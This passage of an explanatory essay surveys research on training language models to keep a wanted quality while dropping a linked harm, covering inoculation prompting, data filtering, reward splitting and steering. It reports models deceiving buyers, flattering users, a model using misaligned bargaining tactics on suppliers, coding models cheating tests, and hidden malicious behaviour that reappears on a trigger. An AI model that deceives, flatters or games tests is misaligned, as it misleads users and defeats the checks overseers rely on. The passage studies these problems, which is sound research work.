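Suppose the buyer starts out unsure about all five features, at 0.5 each, so the total distance from the truth is 2.5. If the seller leaves the buyer certain and right about three features but certain and wrong about two, the distance falls to 2. By this measure the buyer is better off, despite two successful lies. But the measure does catch misleading statements that are literally true, which a fact-checker would pass. It also correlated with human ratings of deception more strongly than four other measures did, at 0.79 across 60 conversations.

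Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-following model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Their headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, comes from the last row. Success fell by a quarter, though they say that performance did not suffer significantly. Results varied so much between conversations that the average is uncertain, but the other models they trained by reinforcement learning, with different algorithms, also scored about 0.4. The model in the last row seems to have been rewarded only for reducing deception, so it is not surprising that it got worse at attracting buyers.

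Filtered fine-tuning removed about half of the misalignment with almost no loss of success, while reducing misalignment from 0.25 to 0.11 lowered success by nearly a quarter. This resembles the frontier in the linear model, where the first reductions in harm sacrifice the least of the wanted quality. But the two points come from different training methods, so they don't trace a single frontier.

In the courtroom, the effect of clean examples wore off with further training for persuasion. The filtered housing model had no further training of this kind, so its good result doesn't show that clean examples are enough if a developer later rewards the model for sales.

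Abdulhai and colleagues compared Llama models before and after ordinary instruction training and found that its effect on deception depended on whether deception helped in the task. In the housing task, the 70-billion-parameter model's misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67. When the same model gave nutrition advice, its misalignment fell from 0.52 to 0.33. Telling the model to be truthful did not help in the housing task, where its misalignment was 0.75 with that instruction.

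### Training for warmth

Developers can also cause harm when they give a model examples of the quality they want and no reward at all. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. They then fine-tuned five models on the result, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. (Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong.)

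In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite replies in the style of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. The rewritten replies were supposed to keep every fact, so the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals to check that only the style had changed.

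The warm models' error rates nevertheless rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologized for a mix-up that had never happened, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named the wrong man.

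The warm models had not simply become less capable. Apart from one drop by the smallest model, they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. They suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that the models learned both habits together. If so, warmth and error merely co-occur in human writing, and a model could learn to be warm without making more errors, just as friends can sometimes disagree kindly.

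But warmth may not have caused all of the errors. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a comparison missing from the original study. They fine-tuned three small models on conversations from the same source, with the replies either left unchanged or rewritten to be warm. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

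| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Medical questions | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Trivia | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |

Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount without any added warmth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which lost little or no accuracy after training on the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which could have changed the models more. The original replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a model that imitates them may pick up their mistakes.

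The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the medical problems and misconceptions, while the models in the earlier study answered freely, which gives a warm model more room to go along with the user. The new sycophancy test was also too hard to be informative, because the untrained models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues matched the training examples to the tests. Training for warmth then did little damage to accuracy, but it still seemed to reduce honesty under pressure. Llama was honest in 50% of the pressure tests before training, 42% after learning to vary its tone with the task, and 27% after learning to be warm everywhere. The other two models were also less honest after learning to be warm everywhere than after learning to vary their tone. Some of the varied-tone examples also taught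 firmness towards mistaken users, so warmth was not the only difference between the two kinds of training.

The studies also disagree about safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful answers.

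### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

The same kind of problem reached users on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with people's doubts and resentments. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its explanation that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

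Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, because the outcome depends on their relative weights, as it does with likes and replies on X.

OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. The trial could not have revealed the problem either, because it relied on users' immediate approval, which the new reward had encouraged.

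OpenAI restored the earlier version instead of trying to penalize the flattery in the new one, so the episode doesn't show how much a penalty would have reduced user approval.

### Flattery and hard bargaining in 2026

Newer models still flatter people. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, on 500 conversations. Of these, 390 tested whether the model would agree too readily, and the other 110 tested whether it would withhold acknowledgment the user deserved. The models were often sycophantic, and about a third of these failures were severe. They rarely withheld deserved acknowledgment, and seven of the eight did so in 5.5% of cases or fewer.

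A prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. But it also made seven of them significantly more likely to deny users acknowledgment they deserved, and about half of the new failures were severe. A different prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of the four models tested with it. These were prompts rather than training penalties, but a penalty on agreement could easily have the same side effect. If the scorer can't distinguish flattery from deserved reassurance, a model can avoid the penalty by giving neither.

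*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model that has learned to resist pressure may also resist good arguments when a user rightly objects to an answer.

Leading models also still mislead people when they have something to gain. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. In the report, Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics on its suppliers to get a better price. The report doesn't show whether a reward for profit had taught it to do this, but being able to find honest arguments evidently isn't enough to make a larger model bargain honestly.

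## Which other training methods can separate two traits that come together?

A penalty lowers the reward for a harmful tactic after the model has discovered it. Developers can instead change the training examples, how they calculate the reward, the instructions given with each example, or the model's internal activity. Most tests of these methods use two traits that researchers paired themselves, such as writing in Spanish and writing in capitals. These tests show whether a method can separate traits that only happen to occur together in the data, which is easier than removing the insult from a joke that depends on it.

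### Deleting harmful text before training

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a typical filter for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A classifier estimates how likely a document is to contain such knowledge, and the developers drop every document that scores above a threshold.

Removing whole documents from the training data also removes their harmless sentences. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams,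 slightly worse on biology than without filtering, and no worse on other subjects. The loss in biology suggests that medical and biological knowledge partly share a cause, since a passage about the immune system teaches both.

Programming and hacking overlap far more. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download the model by early November. It removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The cuts doubled the number of failures, but the released model kept 83% of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

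According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach hacking. The skill came from security material scattered through general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. But to exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out where it goes wrong, which a programmer also does when fixing a bug. Programming skill is largely a step towards hacking, so filtering out the rest of the hacking skill would probably make the model a worse programmer. Maier gives no coding score for a version trained without these cuts, so we don't know how much programming skill they removed.

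Filtering can also remove knowledge that a model needs to avoid the harm. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers mixed text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into clean training data. The models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. But when the researchers also corrected the models' internal activity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a point, perhaps because they represented toxicity more clearly.

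Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medicine. After they taught their models to refuse health questions, the one originally trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more questions on other subjects. They suggest that a model can easily recognize a subject it has never seen, whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hurtful way. Offensive jokes are more like toxic text, because a model that has never read a joke about a drunken Irishman will still have read about Ireland, pubs and drinking, and could combine them into one.

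### Pairs that differ only in the harm

Developers can train a model on matched pairs, which are two answers to the same request, one with the harm and one without. The model learns to prefer the clean answer, and the contrast shows what was wrong with the other more clearly than a collection of clean jokes would. For a joke set in a bar, one punchline would use a drunken Irishman and the other a bartender. Both contain the same pun, so the comparison doesn't teach the model that puns are bad.

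The two answers also have to be equally good, because if the clean punchlines are usually a little flatter, the model may learn to be flat. Edited headlines from *The Onion* would not work, because the editors removed the joke rather than the offence. For some jokes, such as the imitation of a classmate's stammer, nobody can write a clean version. If good comedy writers tried and failed to write clean versions of a set of jokes, that would be some evidence that those jokes depend on the harm.

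### Splitting the reward

Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, and a model trained on those scores becomes wordy. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs that together predict people's preferences. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other as the reward. *RRM* (2024) extends the idea by learning the part of the reward that is independent of length and similar distractions.

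A joke rater could have separate outputs for funniness and offence in the same way. This is the right correction if people's ratings favored offence by accident, for example because the best joke tellers on a forum happened to be rude. But if the surprise comes from the offence, offensive jokes really are funnier to that audience, and a funniness score uncorrelated with offence will underrate them. The method treats both cases alike because it uses only correlations.

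A second difficulty is that training may simply exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100,

where λ was 0, 4 or 8. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model also expressed more confidence (0.84 instead of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1), and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

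The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. A model that has to be brief can drop "I'm not certain, but", and reward models tend to score the confident result highly.

The usual tests would miss this, because they apply the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, since the answers change once a model trains on the new reward. They re-examined a published correction that had cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. Among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without side effects.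 For jokes, a developer would have to train a model on the corrected score and then check its new jokes for funniness and for other kinds of harm.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The penalty on the prosecutor that invented evidence was fixed at 0.3 per tactic, so a false witness worth 0.35 to the prosecutor was still profitable. *Safe RLHF* (2023) avoids this by letting the penalty change during training. One model scores each answer for helpfulness and a second scores it for harm. The developer chooses a cap, d, and training looks for the most helpful model whose average harm is no higher than d. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), it uses the objective

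average helpfulness − λ × (average harm − d).

The penalty weight λ rises when the average harm is above the cap, which lowers the scores of harmful answers, and falls when the average is below the cap, which lets the model give more of them. A false witness that adds 0.35 to an answer's score would stop being worth including once λ had risen far enough.

A cap on average harm still allows some terrible answers. If 99 answers have a harm of 0 and one has a harm of 10, the average is only 0.1. One successor to *Safe RLHF* constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. *Safe RLHF* also does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes a method that produces a model meeting the cap with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via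 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model writes.

These methods select a point on the Pareto frontier, but they don't remove the link between the traits. Like a fixed penalty, they preserve the humor only if the model has another way to be funny without the harm.

### Asking for the harm during training

In October 2025, two teams each published a method called inoculation prompting. The developer keeps the flawed training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then removes the instruction after training. The model learns to show the flaw when asked, and often doesn't show it otherwise.

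In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A copy trained without added instructions learned both habits. A second copy, trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example, afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals, though less consistently than the first. Spanish and capitals are unrelated, so this shows only that the method can separate traits that happen to appear together in the training data.

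In a harder test, the two traits were connected inside the model. Models that learn to write insecure code often also become malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this wider malice by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the models still learned to write insecure code. They think the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so the model doesn't have to change much to predict insecure code.

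Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on persuasion in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on 24,000 replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people argue about each other's opinions. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", the trained model's ordinary replies became less abusive and slightly more persuasive. Four of the five instructions worked. A language model scored persuasiveness, though, and it may have scored replies higher just for being polite. Because the replies were selected for both traits, the two would appear together in the training data even if rudeness didn't make replies more persuasive.

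A repeat of this test by Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, went less well. They used three newer models and added clean examples to the training data. Harassment under ordinary instructions fell from 0.25 to 0.18 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.20 for another, but rose from 0.09 to 0.20 for the third. Fine-tuning also destroyed the persuasiveness of all the models, with or without inoculation, so they could not tell whether inoculation preserves it.

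### Why inoculation can block the wanted trait

Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for what a model learns under an inoculation prompt:

change in ordinary use = k × (level in the training examples − level the prompt already produces),

where k measures how well the learning carries over once the prompt is gone. In 32 comparisons k was close to 1.

Inoculation reduces how much a model learns of any trait the prompt brings out, including traits the developer wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training replies score 0.8 for rudeness and 0.6 for persuasiveness, while the untrained model normally scores 0.1 and 0.3. If telling the model to be rude raises its rudeness to 0.7, training under that instruction adds only 0.1. If the instruction leaves its persuasiveness at 0.3, the model still learns the full 0.3 that it lacks. But if being rude also raises its persuasiveness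 to 0.5, training adds only 0.1 to its persuasiveness too.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that another copy of the model had written to show two traits at once. When the answers were playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity during training blocked nearly all of the brevity and almost none of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness blocked the playfulness but also the empathy. The researchers had paired the traits artificially both times, but the results differed because the model already associated playfulness with empathy but not with brevity.

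Of these experiments, this one is the closest to humor. Before training a comedy model, a developer could run the same check by telling the model to be offensive and seeing whether its jokes get funnier. If they do, inoculating against offence will probably block some of the humor.

The method's success can also depend on the exact wording of the instruction. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers to math problems. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement. Instructions to assume that the user was right worked better, though "Behave as if the above solution is correct" succeeded and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" mostly failed. A well-behaved model may also refuse instructions to misbehave, which limits what the method can do. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes trying ten rewordings before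 finding that a request to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" drew out more of the unwanted behavior.

### Hidden or gone

An inoculated model can usually still do what it has learned not to do by default. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on answers that suggested they were Adolf Hitler. Inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler under ordinary conditions, but did so 90% of the time when they saw the inoculation prompt again. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate of malicious answers fell only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking instructions raised it again.

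This weakness matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes tried to fix it with an instruction that users can't type. They invented a token and taught the model its meaning with about a thousand matched pairs of answers, with and without the unwanted trait. They used the token as the inoculation prompt during training and deleted it before release. In a test with reckless advice on extreme sports, typing the old English prompt made a Qwen model inoculated in the ordinary way give malicious answers to 32% of unrelated questions. The figure was 0.1% for the model trained with the deleted token.

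The matched pairs did not isolate the trait perfectly. The training answers also contained historical background, which the researchers wanted to keep. Two models kept it, but OLMo included it in only 15–49% of its answers, compared with about half after ordinary inoculation. Control models trained on the same examples did not lose the background, so the new token caused the loss.

Africa and Holmes also compared inoculation with gradient routing, which stores what the model learns from flagged examples in extra parameters, then deletes those parameters. One task used programming solutions that cheated by returning only the answer the visible test expected. The table shows the results for OLMo.

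| Method | Cheats under ordinary instructions | Cheats when asked to | Solves problems correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation with clean examples | 5.7% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Inoculation with a deleted token | 5.6% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Gradient routing | 4.7% | 5.0% | 49.9% |

Without any of these methods, the model cheated 87.1% of the time under ordinary instructions. The more thoroughly a method removed the cheating, the fewer problems the model solved. We would expect this if the model learned some useful programming knowledge from the same examples that taught it to cheat. However, gradient routing may just be hard to get right, since its runs for another model failed outright.

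### Rewriting the request after the answer

In inoculation, the developer trains a model on examples of bad behavior under an instruction that asks for it. In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model instead writes its answers under an instruction that discourages the bad behavior. The developer then trains the model on those answers paired with an instruction that allows the behavior. This teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to, and leaves fewer bad answers for a flawed reward to reinforce.

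Recontextualization depends on the discouraging instruction working. When Dogra and colleagues told models to complete jokes without being offensive, the share of toxic jokes barely changed, so recontextualizing those jokes would teach a model very little. If a stronger instruction produced clean but less funny jokes, training on them would teach the model to be less funny. The method can make a good habit the default, but it does not give the model another way to be funny without the insult.

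Recontextualization fits reinforcement learning because the model writes its own answers during training. Inoculation can also work with reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning followed instructions about as well without the inoculation prompt as with it, so the wanted skill carried over.

### Steering the model's internal activity

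Developers can also look for the trait inside the model. Lambert describes how to compute a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as flattery. Developers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the model's activity over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. To suppress the trait, they subtract some of this vector from the model's activity as it writes.

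They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already pushes the model towards flattery during training, so flattering examples teach it less of the habit. This is a form of inoculation that uses a list of numbers instead of a sentence. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the vector after training lowered models' scores on a general knowledge test, especially when they subtracted a lot of it. Adding it during training lowered scores much less.

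In the linear model, if the directions for funniness and offence overlap, erasing the offence direction also removes some of the funniness. Steering a finished model involves no further training, so the model can't learn to make up the loss with more wordplay. The geometry doesn't show why the directions overlap, and a vector computed by comparing offensive jokes with clean ones may also capture differences in subject or style.

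A newer variant replaces the vector with an adapter, a small add-on network that produces the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards. In Africa and Holmes's test with sports advice, it made two of three models harder to provoke into malicious answers, but it also wiped out the historical background. The background and the recklessness had no natural connection, so the method can have large side effects even when two traits occur together by chance.

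### Rewarding only the permitted routes

All these methods try to change which traits a model has. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed changing what counts as success. A developer draws a causal diagram of how an action leads to a reward, marks some paths as forbidden, and gives credit only for the action's effect through the other paths.

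Suppose a feed can show a user either balanced or angry posts (the numbers here are invented). Balanced posts get 10 clicks today and 10 tomorrow. Angry posts get 9 today, but they make the user angrier, which raises tomorrow's clicks to 16. A feed that maximizes total clicks will choose the angry posts, which get 25 clicks to the balanced posts' 20. A path-specific objective counts today's clicks plus the clicks the posts would get tomorrow if the angry posts hadn't changed the user. If tomorrow's number is then 9, the angry posts score only 18, and the feed chooses the balanced ones. This objective still rewards interesting posts but removes the incentive to change the user.

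This method suits cases in which the harm is a step towards the quality, where most of the other methods fail. In the courtroom example, a developer could remove the invented evidence from the transcript and have a fresh juror read the rest. The false witness who was worth 0.35 to the prosecutor would then be worth nothing, however convincing the invention. A small additional penalty would make honesty the better choice.

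A company can't observe what would have happened if a user had never seen the angry posts, so it has to estimate this with a model of how opinions change. Striking out invented evidence is easier, provided the auditor finds all of it. The objective also removes only the incentive to use a forbidden route, so posts may still make people angry by accident.

It doesn't provide a new way to produce the quality either, so a prankster who gets no credit for frightening people still has to find another way to be funny.

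### Caps and prices

When a developer can't separate two traits, they can cap the harm or penalize each unit of it. With complete information, the two methods are equivalent. In the linear model with a correlation of 0.6, capping the harm at 0.3 halves it and keeps 94% of the quality. A penalty of about 0.35 per unit of harm produces the same joke.

A cap on the harm and a penalty for it give different results when the developer has misjudged how closely the harm and the quality are linked. If the correlation is actually 0.9, the cap still holds the harm at 0.3, but the quality drops to 69%. The penalty keeps 98% of the quality but lets the harm rise to 0.78. A cap therefore makes more sense for harms that nobody should have to bear, and a penalty for mild ones such as swearing, where losing good material may be the bigger mistake.

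Developers cap some kinds of content at zero. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, prohibited sexual content involving minors, including in fiction.

### Rules for different audiences and settings

Other content is harmful only for some audiences, and developers can leave the model able to produce it and control when it does. The 2025 Model Spec ruled out erotica and extreme gore by default but made exceptions for settings such as history, news and art. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets a fiction-writing service ask for depictions of violence, though Claude can still hold back if, for example, the user seems to be a child.

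A developer who filters the material out of the training data loses this option. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content before training, which probably makes the model worse at writing an adult love scene for every user, including a novelist. Storing a skill in removable parameters is more flexible. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this can produce two models, one with a risky skill for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A comedy writer and a school could likewise get different versions.

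An audience can accept a risk only for itself. The 2025 Model Spec let users ask the model to roast them, as long as the roast didn't encourage real self-hatred, but did not let them request the same insults about somebody else. That rule protects a named colleague more clearly than it protects a nationality, since consenting adults can still enjoy a joke about a drunken Irishman. Audience members can also copy a joke and post it publicly. An age check would establish that the reader of a sexual story is an adult, but not that a real person described in it had agreed to appear.
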